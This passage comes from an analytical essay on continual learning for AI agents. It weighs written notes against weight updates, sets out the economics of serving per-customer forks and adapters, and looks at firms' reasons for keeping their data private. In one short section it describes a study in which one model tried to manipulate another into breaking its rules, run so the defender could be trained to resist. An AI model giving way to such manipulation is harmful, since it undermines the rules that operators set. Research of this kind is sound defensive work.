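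These comparisons also don't show how much of the benefit came from training on the firm's own work. Kimi K2.5 was already a capable model that anyone could download, so Cursor didn't have to create all of Composer's advantage itself. Intercom won't name the open-weight model under Fin Apex, partly because it plans to switch to others over time. It switched for Apex 2.0, which it claims on Fin's product page achieves 8.6 per cent more confirmed resolutions than the first version. Intercom credits the improvement to both a stronger base model and new training data, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

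Intercom says in Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* that Apex raised one gaming customer's resolution rate overnight from 68 to 75 per cent. Fin had previously used Claude Sonnet 4.0, which is older than the models in the table, so any newer model might have produced some of that improvement.

Other reported gains are weaker evidence. *The Case for Specialized AI* (Chen and Burch, 2026) reports that in surveys with major firms, lawyers preferred Harvey's answers to GPT-4's 97 per cent of the time. Harvey had by then built a custom case-law model with OpenAI. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Harvey's product also breaks each question into many smaller tasks, so the custom model may not fully explain the preference. The newsletter Gradient Flow mentions improvements of 10 to 30 percentage points on narrow tasks, but these are examples that people described to it and that it did not test.

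### How many firms train their own models?

Most teams that build AI products rely on prompts and retrieval. For the most detailed study, *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 agents in use or in pilot tests. Fourteen teams used only unmodified models, five used supervised fine-tuning, and one used reinforcement learning. Four of the five teams that used supervised fine-tuning also used unmodified models.

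The teams said that training took a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it whenever they moved to a new model version. Two teams didn't need to train because existing models met their requirements. Agents that had to answer within a fixed time were an exception, and three of the four used some form of weight training. Pan and colleagues found their first participants through their own professional network, so the sample is better evidence of these reasons than of the exact share of firms that fine-tune.

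Larger surveys also find that training is a minority practice, though they ask different questions:

| Survey | Responses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amplify Partners, June 2025 | Hundreds | 41% fine-tune models; 70% use retrieval |
| LangChain, November and December 2025 | 1,340 | 57% do not fine-tune |
| Amplify Partners, 2026 | 1,048 | 17% use open-weight models fine-tuned by their own team; 9% use models trained from scratch |

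The 41 and 17 per cent figures measure different things, so the fall between them doesn't show that fine-tuning has become less common. The 41 per cent, from *The 2025 AI Engineering Report* (Yaron, 2025), covers fine-tuning of any model. The 17 per cent, from *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026), a survey presented at an industry conference, covers only open-weight models that the respondent's team had trained. In the later survey, 48 per cent of respondents had no system for fine-tuning, so about half had one, whether or not it had produced a model they were using.

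None of these samples represents firms in general. About two-thirds of Yaron's respondents in 2026 worked at organizations with fewer than 100 people. LangChain, which published *State of Agent Engineering*, sells tools for building agents, and 63 per cent of the report's respondents worked in technology. The surveys also count respondents rather than measure how much work the models do. Intercom would appear as one respondent with a custom model, though Fin handles about two million conversations a week.

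A team that trained a model once and a team that retrains it every week would also look the same in these results, so we can't tell from the surveys how many firms have a model that keeps learning.

### Performance, cost and ownership

Firms have three main reasons to train a model, and they differ in whether one round of training is enough. The first is better performance on a narrow task. Better prompts can help, but Gradient Flow reports that teams often find each fix to a prompt causes a failure somewhere else. If the task changes little, as with sorting invoices, a firm could train a model once and use it for years. Customer support changes more, but much of the change is in facts, such as a returns policy, that the model can look up. Intercom's support agent, Fin, looks up each business's policies when it answers. A support firm needs to train its model again only when customers bring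 problems that the model handles badly even with the right information. It can then train one new version for all its clients, as Intercom does.

Cutting costs doesn't require continual learning either. If a smaller model can do the job after one round of training, it will stay cheap to run as long as the job stays the same, and each further round adds to the cost. The savings depend on how heavily the firm uses the model. Teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues considered the running costs of even the best models negligible compared with the pay of the experts those models assisted. Yet 40 per cent of Yaron's respondents in 2026 said cost regularly limited how ambitiously they used AI.

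Intercom had an especially strong reason to cut costs. It charges $0.99 for each question that Fin resolves, and it initially lost money at that price while running GPT-4, according to Fin's *General intelligence isn't the bottleneck*. The head of its AI group expected Apex only to be cheaper, but realized during training that it would also be better. Customers still pay $0.99, so Intercom keeps the saving.

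Ownership is a less precise motive, because firms want two different things from it. One is protection against a supplier that might raise its prices, retire a model or start competing with its customers. A firm can get this protection by keeping a copy of an open-weight model, even without training it, as long as it can run the copy or find someone else to run it.

The other reason is to gain an advantage that competitors can't buy. Intercom argues that companies using the same general-purpose model as everyone else have no lasting way to stand out. It calls its own setup a flywheel, because data from Fin's work with customers lets it keep training new models that do better at tasks the system can barely handle. One round of training would not give a lasting advantage, because competitors can train models too. Intercom estimated its lead at about a year. A firm that wants to stay ahead has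 to keep learning from its own work and avoid sharing what it learns with competitors.

Of these motives, only this one gives firms a reason to keep making their models more different, and only from other companies' models. Intercom wants Fin to differ from Decagon's assistant, but it gains nothing from making copies of Fin differ from one another. It also doesn't need to preserve any particular set of weights to keep its lead, because it can switch to a better base model and train it on the data it has collected, as it has already done once.

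Owning a model also gives a company a reason to sell access to it. Intercom's *Never stop disrupting yourself; introducing the Fin API platform* announces that the company is opening its models to businesses that want to build their own agents, with contracts starting at $250,000 a year. Every firm that signs up adds more instances of the same models.

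## Do long-running jobs need an AI whose weights change, or are written notes enough?

An agent that does the same job for months accumulates knowledge that no other copy has. If it maintains a company's software, for example, it learns facts, such as where the database is, and procedures, such as how to release a new version safely. The people it works with correct its mistakes and tell it how they like things done. With enough practice, it might also develop tacit skill, which experienced workers have but can't fully explain, such as a feel for which changes are likely to break something.

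An agent can keep facts, procedures and corrections in a file. If that is all it needs, agents doing different jobs can keep using the same weights. But if a job takes tacit skill that an agent can only get through training, the operator has a reason to give that agent its own weights.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark written by more than 50 professionals, describes both kinds of learning with one formula:

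$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $s$ is everything the agent stores outside them, $e$ is its latest experience, and $U$ is the procedure that updates $\theta$ and $s$. An agent that learns through text changes only $s$, so two such agents that start with the same $\theta$ still have the same $\theta$ however long they work.

One of the benchmark's tasks shows how knowledge builds up on a job. An engineering team uses an old version of a processor design, and the agent has to list which later bug fixes affect the team's chips. In later assignments it uses this list to explain a faulty counter, adapt the fixes to the old design, get them past a security review and write a notice for customers. It also has to remember that one fix needs a signal the old design doesn't have, but all of this knowledge would fit in a file.

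### Learning by writing things down

HunterJay's *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how an agent could learn on the job with its weights frozen. After finishing a task, the agent writes short memories, such as a company's preferred language, which stay in its context permanently. It also saves detailed documentation to a disk for later instances to search. Many programmers already use coding agents this way, with a file of standing instructions that the agent loads at the start of each session.

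Written notes take up space in a model's context. HunterJay imagines a model with a context of a million tokens that needs half of it for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each, it fills the other half in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a new model, which inherits the notes, compresses them and continues the work. The numbers are made up, and HunterJay considers 1,000 tokens per task very high. An agent that added only 1,000 tokens a day would take 500 days to fill the same space.

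An agent can lose information when it writes notes, because it has to guess what a later instance will need and won't already know. The later instance may fail to look up the right document, or may apply a note where it doesn't belong. HunterJay found that one model, Kimi K2.5, kept bringing up notes unrelated to the conversation.

Compaction loses information too. When a long session fills the context, the agent replaces the text so far with a summary and continues from that, so later rounds summarize earlier summaries. If each summary is a sixth as long as the text it replaces, and every part of the text gets equal space, a 60,000-token conversation shrinks to 10,000 tokens after one round and fewer than 300 after three. Unless the agent has saved the original somewhere, it can't recover what the summaries left out.

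### Learning by changing the weights

An operator can instead turn an agent's experience into training examples and use them to adjust the model's weights. The knowledge then takes up no context, and the agent doesn't have to search for it. But the same weights hold everything else the model has learned, so training it on something new can damage what it already knows. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting, which they first described in small networks in 1989. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that it still happens in large language models, with some evidence that it is worse in larger ones.

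How much a model forgets when its weights change depends partly on how it is trained. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, reports pronounced forgetting from off-policy training, which uses examples the current model didn't generate. On-policy reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers, changes its earlier behaviour less and causes less forgetting. Operators can also limit forgetting by mixing old examples with new ones, or by training an adapter and leaving the base weights unchanged. *Transformer* compares an adapter to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can adjust the recipes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

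A single agent also produces little to train on. HunterJay argues that a day's or even a month's record of work is too small to teach a model new things reliably. Each update also creates an untested version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the example of a coding assistant whose weights change as users accept or reject its suggestions. After six months, it no longer has the weights that evaluators checked.

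### Saxophones and linear algebra

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, doesn't think an agent that only writes notes could do a whole job as well as a person. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published in August 2026, he imagines a student who tries to play the saxophone for the first time, writes down what she learned and leaves. Another beginner reads her notes, tries to play and adds to them. Patel argues that no matter how many students add to the notes, reading them wouldn't let a new student play well on the first try. He thinks the experience has to accumulate in one player's brain at some point, and he expects the same of many skills that AIs will need at work. He predicts that AIs will become more diverse than today's handful of similar models because they will have different experiences.

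The saxophone example is convincing for a beginner, but a language model starting office work has already learned to program, write reports and read contracts. It is more like a good clarinettist picking up the saxophone, who would learn a good deal from a page of notes on fingering. An agent can also leave tools for later instances. If it works out how to reconcile two sets of accounts, it can save a program that does this, and the next instance only has to run it.

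HunterJay distinguishes having the right information for a job from being more intelligent. Notes can supply the information, and intelligence improves when the developer releases a new model every few months. On this view, work for companies gives developers little reason to update weights during use. HunterJay concedes that notes don't yet work very well, and attributes this to models being poor at writing and using them. Developers could train models to do both better by having one instance write notes and rewarding it for how well the next instance does with them. HunterJay hasn't tested this idea, but it needs no theoretical breakthrough.

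Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks notes have a deeper limit. His examples of "real" continual learning in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) are the human brain and game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, which permanently change their own weights (or the brain's equivalent) as they gain experience. In a thought experiment, he removes all linear algebra from a language model's training data and then puts linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books.

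His reason is that a language model produces each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, and later layers can't send their results back to earlier ones. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices and how to multiply them, and Byrnes argues that linear algebra takes more of these successive steps than one pass allows. The model can write out its reasoning, but he thinks this doesn't help, because for the next token it has to make sense of the textbooks and its notes all over again with the same weights. A person's brain would change as she studied the textbooks for months.

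In the discussion under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a commenter replied that written text carries results from the late layers back to the early ones. A model could write a clear explanation of what a matrix is, and on later passes its early layers could turn that into a usable representation. Reinforcement learning might teach it to write explanations that suit its own early layers. Byrnes answered that this only gives the model a better textbook, and that no textbook could teach eigenvectors in a single pass. The two agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, though nobody has run it, but disagreed about whether future models of the same kind would fail too.

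Few jobs require mastering a field that is missing from the training data. A bookkeeper's agent already has the concepts of bookkeeping and only needs information about the company's books. The argument matters more for original research, and Byrnes thinks the same weakness shows up in private codebases with many interlocking parts. He also doubts that language models could overcome this weakness by training new concepts into their own weights, so he may think some of this work needs a different kind of AI.

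### Nightly training against repeated summaries

*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model remembers more of a long project through compaction or through its weights. Dennis and at least one of his co-authors work for a company called i14, and Dennis also works for the University of Melbourne.

Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 write ten conversations, each 50,000 to 65,000 tokens long, in which a programmer and an assistant work on a software project. From these they drew 1,146 questions about the user's preferences, corrections to the assistant's mistakes, and facts about the project. In the compaction test, the model's context held a summary one-sixth as long as the original conversation, followed by about 60,000 tokens of new work on the same project. They repeated this twice more, each time summarizing everything so far, and asked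 about the original conversation.

For the alternative, Claude extracted facts from the original conversation and three later ones, then wrote about 20 short practice conversations for each fact. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter on these, about 18,000 for each project, and asked the same questions with nothing in the context. They mean this to happen overnight, as a rough equivalent of what sleep does for human memory. The model in every test was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and these are the percentages of questions it got right:

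| What the model had | Preferences (184) | Corrections (154) | Project facts (808) | All (1,146) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.8 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| Context after three compactions | 62.0 | 36.3 | 31.5 | 36.8 |
| Adapter, no context | 94.3 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 80.4 |
| Full original conversation | 91.1 | 93.0 | 89.3 | 90.1 |

The adapter beat compaction on all ten projects, with overall scores between 73.8 and 87.3 per cent. Most of the loss from compaction came in the first round, when accuracy fell to 43.2 per cent. Training took 1.5 hours on a data-centre GPU or 8.2 hours on a high-end consumer one. Dennis and colleagues estimate that the whole process costs about $5 per user per night.

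This is good evidence that repeated summarizing loses detail, but not that keeping notes does. Claude extracted about 920 facts per project. At perhaps 40 tokens each, the whole list would be about 37,000 tokens, which is shorter than the original conversation, so it would have fit in the model's context. Dennis and colleagues didn't test giving the model the whole list or letting it search its old conversations. Either would be a fairer test of the system HunterJay describes.

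Claude also wrote the conversations, chose the questions, produced the training data and marked the answers, so its mistakes could pass through every stage. One of the paper's sample lessons is the false claim that Python's standard library has no function called hmac.new. Somebody could delete that line from a notes file, but to correct an adapter, the operator would have to remove the lesson from the training data and train again.

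The experiment also avoided the main danger of weight-based learning, which is that new training overwrites old. The researchers trained a fresh adapter each time on all the data so far. But a user who had one such conversation a day would produce about 90 times as much training data in a year as the experiment used, and the operator would be tempted to update an old adapter instead. The researchers didn't check whether training had damaged the model's general ability or its willingness to refuse harmful requests.

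Like the hypernetwork's adapters for individual users, these adapters are made from text, so an operator who kept the list of facts could make new ones for a newer base model.

### Tests of skill

The questions in that experiment asked for information, whereas the saxophone argument is about skill. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing skill. It gave Qwen3-8B, another small open model, complicated rules to follow while a second model tried to talk it into breaking them. The second model changed its tactics as Qwen3-8B improved, so memorizing the right responses wasn't enough.

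The defender worked through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. One version kept examples from earlier scenarios in its context. Other versions trained an adapter during the work, based on a program's check of whether the model had followed the rules. They stored recent attempts and trained on them repeatedly, which is important when each situation happens only once.

The untrained model followed the rules 27.2 per cent of the time. Adding examples to its context didn't help (24.1 per cent), while the best of three training methods raised the score to 75.2 per cent. The trained model also forgot less. Its final score on earlier groups was on average 4.2 points below its best, compared with 8.9 points for the model with examples.

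This supports Patel, but only on one task. The version that learned from its context was given examples rather than carefully written advice. The researchers come from companies, including Resolute Labs and Incept Labs, which sponsored the computing power. Nearly every customer would want a model that resists manipulation, so a developer could train that skill into the shared weights.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a study led from the University of California, Berkeley, compared eight methods on the same small model. In one test, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then to answer biology questions. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, improved its financial answers by almost 40 per cent, but nearly all of the gain disappeared when the model moved on to biology. Only one method, a form of self-distillation,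 finished at or above the untrained model's performance on all three tasks. It changes the weights, but uses the model's previous version as a teacher to keep the new behaviour close to the old.

In practice, an operator could easily keep some of what GEPA lost by saving the financial instructions and loading them again for financial work, which the test didn't allow. Self-distillation struggled to replace outdated facts. On a series of linked tasks in web applications, where each action affected the next, both a written playbook and fine-tuning helped at every length the researchers tried.

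These three studies used models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and larger models may write and use notes much better. *Continual Learning Exam* tested larger models whose weights were frozen but which could keep any notes and skills they chose. Each of its 120 tasks has five stages, and an agent that fails one can't go on to the next. Even with feedback and a second attempt, the best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed only 47.67 per cent of the stages and finished 28 tasks.

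That poor result may have little to do with notes, because to pass a stage an agent had to satisfy every item on a checklist that averaged 27 items. Opus 5 passed 66 per cent of the second stages it reached, 69 per cent of the third, 85 per cent of the fourth and 70 per cent of the fifth, so it didn't do steadily worse as the jobs went on, though the tasks where it got that far may have been easier. The benchmark didn't include runs of the same agents with their notes wiped between tasks, so we don't know how much the notes contributed. Six models averaged 28.2 per cent with one set of agent software and 16.8 per cent with another, so better software around a frozen model may still bring large gains.

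### Which jobs would give an agent its own weights?

Agents in most office jobs would probably have separate files but the same weights. An agent that manages a client's account, keeps a firm's books or maintains an ordinary program mainly needs to know what happened, what people prefer and which mistakes to avoid. Much of this is lost in compaction, when the agent summarizes its earlier work, but an operator can prevent that by saving the details first. If there are too many details to search quickly, an adapter might work better, and the operator could still rebuild it from the saved text.

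Changing the weights has a clearer advantage over written notes when a job depends on practice and somebody can score the results. But a customer needs a separate version only if the skill is specific to that customer, because a developer can train widely useful skills into the shared model, as Cursor does with what Composer learns from programmers. A company with its own programming language, or a factory with unusual machines, might need skills that no other customer would provide data for. Such a customer would also have to produce enough scored work to train on, which favours large organizations.

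*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a scenario in which companies pay for weights that a supplier continually updates on each company's code, internal documents and messages. Everyone in a company would use the same version, which would cost less to serve than a separate model for each person. If custom weights arrive this way, they will differ between companies, but agents within a company will still differ only in their files.

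Original research is the hardest case to judge. If Byrnes is right, an AI that spent years on an unpublished theory would need to change its weights to understand its own ideas, and the next base model couldn't learn those ideas from public text. None of these experiments lasted nearly that long. Dennis and colleagues followed each project through only four conversations.

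## What does it cost to serve every customer a different model?

A supplier that gives every customer a different model can no longer process their requests in one batch. Its chips have to read a separate set of weights for each customer, and they sit idle most of the time while those weights load. This idle time costs far more than storing the extra copies.

### Why a shared model is cheap to run

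To produce a token, a chip reads the model's weights from its memory once for the whole batch, then does the arithmetic separately for each request. The time for one reading is

$$t_{\text{read}} = \frac{N_{\text{total}} \times b}{M}$$

where $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of weights, $b$ is the number of bytes per weight, and $M$ is the memory bandwidth, meaning how many bytes the chip can read per second. The time for the arithmetic is

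$$t_{\text{compute}} = \frac{2 \times N_{\text{active}} \times B}{F}$$

where $B$ is the number of requests in the batch and $F$ is the number of operations the chip can do per second. The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per weight. $N_{\text{active}}$ is the number of weights that each token uses. It is smaller than $N_{\text{total}}$ in a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its weights into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. In a large batch, different tokens use different experts, so the chip has to read nearly all of them.

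As long as reading takes longer than the arithmetic, another request costs almost nothing. The chip is fully used when the two times are equal, which happens at a batch size of

$$B^* = \frac{F}{M} \times \frac{b}{2} \times \frac{N_{\text{total}}}{N_{\text{active}}}$$

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek runs it on Nvidia's H800 chips. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, gives the H800 and the similar H100 a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second when each weight takes up one byte. (NVIDIA advertises twice that speed for the H100, but only for calculations in which the chip can skip half the multiplications.) This gives

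$$B^* = \frac{1{,}979}{3.35} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{671}{37} \approx 295 \times 18.1 \approx 5{,}400$$

So the supplier needs about 5,400 answers in progress at once to use its chips fully. The model is too big for a single H800, but splitting it evenly across many chips increases reading speed and computing speed by the same factor, so this number doesn't change.

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel put the best batch size for this model at more than 2,400. The figure comes from his interview with Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, in which Patel is an investor. Pope multiplied a hardware ratio of about 300 by 8, because he assumed DeepSeek uses 32 of its 256 experts for each token. It uses 8, plus one expert and some other layers that every token shares, so the ratio of total to active weights is about 18. With that correction, Pope's method also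 gives about 5,400. Pope adds that operators usually use batches two or three times larger than the formula gives, because real chips don't reach their theoretical speeds.

DeepSeek's setup fits the larger number better. DeepSeek generates answers on groups of 320 chips, with one expert on each, and an expert usually processes no more than 256 tokens at a time. Memory is still the bottleneck at that size, as the formula predicts, because a chip has to process about 295 tokens for each weight it reads before computation becomes the limit. If the load is even, 256 tokens per expert means roughly 8,000 requests at once.

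### One user on a fork

Generating each token for a lone user requires reading only the 37 billion weights that the token uses, which takes 11 milliseconds of one H800's time. In a full batch, each token takes 37 microseconds, so the lone user's tokens cost about 295 times as much. The ratio of total to active weights doesn't affect this multiple, because the chip doesn't read unused experts.

Patel's estimate of a penalty of 100 times or more is therefore reasonable, and Pope says it can reach a thousand. A few more users on the same fork don't help much. Liu gives a formula for the share of experts that a batch of $B$ requests uses, if tokens choose their experts evenly. For DeepSeek-V3 it is

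$$f(B) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{8}{256}\right)^B$$

Adding the weights that every token uses gives these theoretical costs:

| Requests in the batch | Share of experts read | Cost per token, relative to a full batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 295 |
| 10 | 27% | 155 |
| 64 | 87% | 73 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 5 |
| 5,400 | 100% | 1 |

Serving ten requests together only halves the cost per token compared with serving one alone, because the requests mostly use different experts in the model. The requests can all come from one customer's agents, and a firm with a thousand agents working at once on its own fork would pay about five times the best price.

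Measurements show a similar pattern. *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) tested a sparse model, which uses only some of its experts for each token. Its total output was 20 times higher with 768 simultaneous requests than with two. But going from 384 to 768 requests added only 4 per cent, so a real server can stop benefiting from more requests well before the theoretical limit.

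The formula leaves out the vectors that a model stores for each conversation's context. The chip has to read these separately for every request, however large the batch is. Long contexts therefore make the shared model more expensive too, which reduces the fork's relative disadvantage. The fork's extra cost also comes mainly from generating text, not reading it. A model processes many tokens of a prompt in parallel, so a long document acts as a batch. Having a fork read one for a single user therefore costs little extra.

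The penalty also depends on the chip. Nvidia's H20, an export model, reads memory slightly faster than the H800 but does less than a sixth as much arithmetic. On an H20, a lone user's tokens cost only 37 times as much as a full batch's, mostly because the chip is worse at serving many users at once. The H20 needs only about 670 simultaneous requests to be fully used. Liu calculates that 16 H20s could hold up to 644 requests with contexts of about 8,000 tokens, so a fairly large firm could run its own fork on them with little waste. Pope says the ratio of computing speed to memory bandwidth on Nvidia's main chips has stayed fairly stable over several generations, so a new generation may not remove the penalty.

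### What the monthly bill might look like

Converting these ratios to dollars requires some assumptions. Pope uses a rent of about $2 an hour for one GPU. If DeepSeek's group of 320 chips serves 8,000 requests at once and gives each a new token every 20 milliseconds, an interval Pope says is common, it generates 400,000 tokens per second at a cost of $0.44 per million. This estimate is about 20 times the theoretical minimum, but more realistic. It excludes the cost of processing prompts and training.

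A fork of DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes. Eight H100s have only 640 gigabytes of memory between them, but NVIDIA's H200 has 141 gigabytes, so eight of those are enough. At the same rent, they cost $11,680 a month, whether or not anyone is using them. Here are the bills for four invented customers:

| Customer | Tokens written per month | Shared model | Own fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light user | 300,000 | $0.13 | $11,680 |
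| Heavy user with agents | 100 million | $44 | $11,680 |
| Firm with 100 moderate users | 1 billion | $444 | $11,680 |
| Firm with 10,000 heavy users | 1 trillion | $444,000 | $467,000 |

The fork costs the heavy user about 260 times as much as the shared model. If one person kept the server busy all month, a million tokens would cost $22, or 50 times the shared price. But the heavy user needs the server for only about 139 of the month's 730 hours, and the light user needs it for 25 minutes. The $22 figure depends on how long the server takes to produce each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and when chips split every layer between them, each layer requires two small exchanges of data. Liu measured about 33 microseconds for each exchange, so a token would take about 5 milliseconds, mostly spent on these exchanges.

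A supplier could avoid paying for idle chips by loading a fork only when its owner arrives, but someone with a quick question wouldn't want to wait for it to load. In tests of *MinT*, a system described below, merging an adapter into a 30-billion-weight model and loading the resulting 61-gigabyte copy took nearly seven minutes. A supplier that had already stored the fork could skip the merging, but would have to load 11 times as much data for a fork of DeepSeek-V3.

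If demand is steady, the largest firm pays only 5 per cent more for its own fork, because it can keep 320 chips almost fully busy. But if its employees work mostly in the daytime and it needs twice as many chips at the busiest hour, the fork costs about twice as much as the shared model. A supplier with customers in many time zones has steadier demand.

### How adapters share the cost

With adapters, customers can have different weights and still share a batch. If $x$ is the input to a layer, the customized model computes

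$$(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)$$

The server reads $W$ once and computes $Wx$ for every customer, then adds each customer's $B(Ax)$, which takes far less arithmetic than $Wx$. Punica and S-LoRA, two systems from 2023, made it practical to do this for many adapters at once. *MinT* (Mind Lab, 2026), a more recent system, trains and serves adapters on a shared base model.

*MinT* measured one adapter for a model with 4 billion weights at 264 megabytes. The model itself takes up about 8 gigabytes. A million adapters would therefore need 264 terabytes of storage, while a million forks would need 8,000 terabytes. The compact adapters that Li and colleagues developed would need under 14 terabytes. Storing a few hundred megabytes for each user isn't a serious obstacle for a large company.

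Smaller adapters help more with serving, because the chip has to read every adapter in the batch. If 64 customers each send a request to this 4-billion-weight model and share the same weights, the chip reads 8 gigabytes for each round of tokens. With a separate 264-megabyte adapter for each customer, it reads 25 gigabytes, and with 64 forks it reads 512. The measured adapter's matrix $B$ has 32 columns. An adapter with one column would be about 8 megabytes, and 64 of them would add only 7 per cent to the 8 gigabytes of shared weights.

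The extra arithmetic also takes time. In *MinT*'s tests, a 4-billion-weight model generated 15.6 tokens per second with a separate adapter and 20.6 with the adapter merged into its weights. For a 30-billion-weight model, the speeds were 5.7 and 6.9. Keeping the adapter separate made each token take 21 to 32 per cent longer. That slowdown is small compared with the benefit of sharing a batch, but a firm that can fill its own servers would do better to merge the adapter and run the result as a fork.

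Mind Lab also built a catalogue of a million small adapters for the larger model, any of which a customer could request by name. A server with four GPUs kept up to 550 of them in its ordinary memory and would have to fetch any other from shared storage before using it. The largest batch tested used 64 different adapters.

This makes it harder to spread requests across servers, because a customer with an adapter gets a quick answer only from a server that already has it loaded. If that server is busy, the operator can make the customer wait or load the adapter on another server, which also takes time. When requests from 16 customers whose adapters weren't loaded arrived together, the server loaded the adapters one after another, and the delay grew from 1.4 seconds for the first customer to 23 seconds for the last.

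Adding new adapters can also slow responses to existing customers. In one test, Mind Lab added 16 adapters to a busy server and started using them immediately. Before the change, 95 per cent of existing customers' requests got their first token within 0.5 seconds. Afterwards, it took 21 seconds to reach the same percentage. Loading new adapters in the background before they were used prevented the longest delays, but preparing 32 took nearly seven minutes. A supplier that retrains adapters every night would have to load a new version for each active customer every day.

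Mind Lab's *MinT* team built the software, so it has an interest in showing that this can work. A companion paper, *On the Scaling of PEFT* (2026), describes a possible future in which millions of personal models last for years and share one base. An adapter would hold a person's preferences, skills and habits with tools, while facts and documents would stay in searchable storage outside the model.

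The companion paper also reports that accuracy on problems from a mathematics competition rose from 36 per cent with one adapted version of a model to 49 per cent when 198 versions voted on the answers. This gives an operator a reason to keep varied copies, but the operator has to pay for 198 answers to each question.

### Running a model at home

Someone who runs a model on their own computer normally has a batch of one anyway. The computer reads the same number of bytes for a fork as for the original model, so customization doesn't make the model more expensive to run. A 4-billion-weight model that takes up 8 gigabytes could generate at most 50 tokens per second on a machine that reads 400 gigabytes per second, and a fork would have the same limit.

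The disadvantage is that the model has to fit in the computer's memory. Few people own a computer with 671 gigabytes of fast memory, so most of them must choose between a small model they can change freely and a much larger one they share. *On the Scaling of PEFT* gives some evidence for the larger one. Reinforcement learning on all the weights of a 1.5-billion-weight model achieved 8 per cent of the possible improvement on a mathematics test, while training only a small adapter on a 32-billion-weight model achieved 21 per cent. The comparison changed both the size of the model and the training method, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. But a person who wants a capable assistant may do better with a small adjustment to a strong shared model than with full control of a weak one.

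### Who can afford their own weights?

For an individual, training an adapter can cost more than using it. Dennis and colleagues estimated that training costs $5 a night, which comes to $150 a month. That is more than three times the heavy user's $44 for answers from the shared model, and over a thousand times the light user's 13 cents. An ordinary subscription could not cover nightly training at that price, but it could cover an adapter that the supplier retrains once a month or one that a hypernetwork generates from a profile.

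A fork is too expensive for nearly all individuals unless they run it at home. Gwern suggests a price of more than $1,000 a month, which is close to the $1,460 monthly rent for one H100. One H100 can hold a fork of Mind Lab's 30-billion-weight model, with 19 gigabytes left for context. A wealthy customer could have their own fairly capable model at that price, but not one of the largest open models. Some people do pay more for a smaller batch. Patel mentions coding services that charge six times the normal price to write 2.5 times as fast, which Pope attributes mainly to batch size.

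For a firm, the value of the work matters more than the ratio to the shared price. The firm with 100 moderate users would pay $117 per employee each month for its fork, which is 26 times the price of sharing but small compared with a salary. If an adapter did the job equally well, the firm would waste most of that money, and experiments so far give little reason to expect a fork to do better. A firm with enough traffic to fill a large batch risks less money by choosing a fork.

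AI vendors can serve many clients from one custom model. Intercom's Fin handles two million conversations a week. If each took 1,000 generated tokens, a custom model as large as DeepSeek-V3 would need to generate about 3,300 tokens per second on average, which a few eight-chip servers could probably manage. Intercom charges $0.99 for each question Fin resolves, so Fin's income would easily cover the server rent. But if Intercom gave each client a separate model of that size, each client would need about 11,800 resolved questions a month to cover the rent on its own server.

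## Why might what one customer's AI learns never be pooled with the rest?

A supplier could train the shared model on records of one customer's agent at work, and every other customer's instances would then gain what that agent had learned. Instances will keep different knowledge only if customers keep their lessons private or the supplier is unable or unwilling to use them.

### Know-how that firms want to keep

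Suppose a chemical company's agent learns, over a year of failed batches, that a reaction works only if the mixture cools slowly. If the AI supplier trains its shared model on the agent's records, a competitor that asks about the same reaction may get the same advice. The company paid for the failed batches, and its competitor would get the result for the price of a subscription. The company might also lose trade secret protection, which in the United States and the European Union requires the owner to have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret.

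Customers as a group might still gain from pooling. Much of what agents learn, such as how to use an awkward piece of software, is less sensitive, and a model that had learned from a thousand firms would serve each of them better. But one firm's data makes little difference to such a model, so each firm has a reason to withhold its own data while benefiting from everyone else's.

The main suppliers currently promise businesses that they won't pool their data by default. OpenAI tells customers of its business products and its programming interface (API), "We do not train our models on your data by default". API customers can choose to share data, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic's terms for businesses state that "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services", according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.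 A customer can waive this by joining the Development Partner Program, and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* then allow Anthropic to use whatever the customer submits, "including to train models". Google and Microsoft make similar promises to their business customers.

Anthropic has the opposite default for consumers. It may train on their chats with Claude unless they opt out. Even after they opt out, according to ConductAtlas, it may train on chats they send as feedback or that it flags for safety review. ChatGPT users can also turn training off, or use a temporary chat, which OpenAI doesn't train on.

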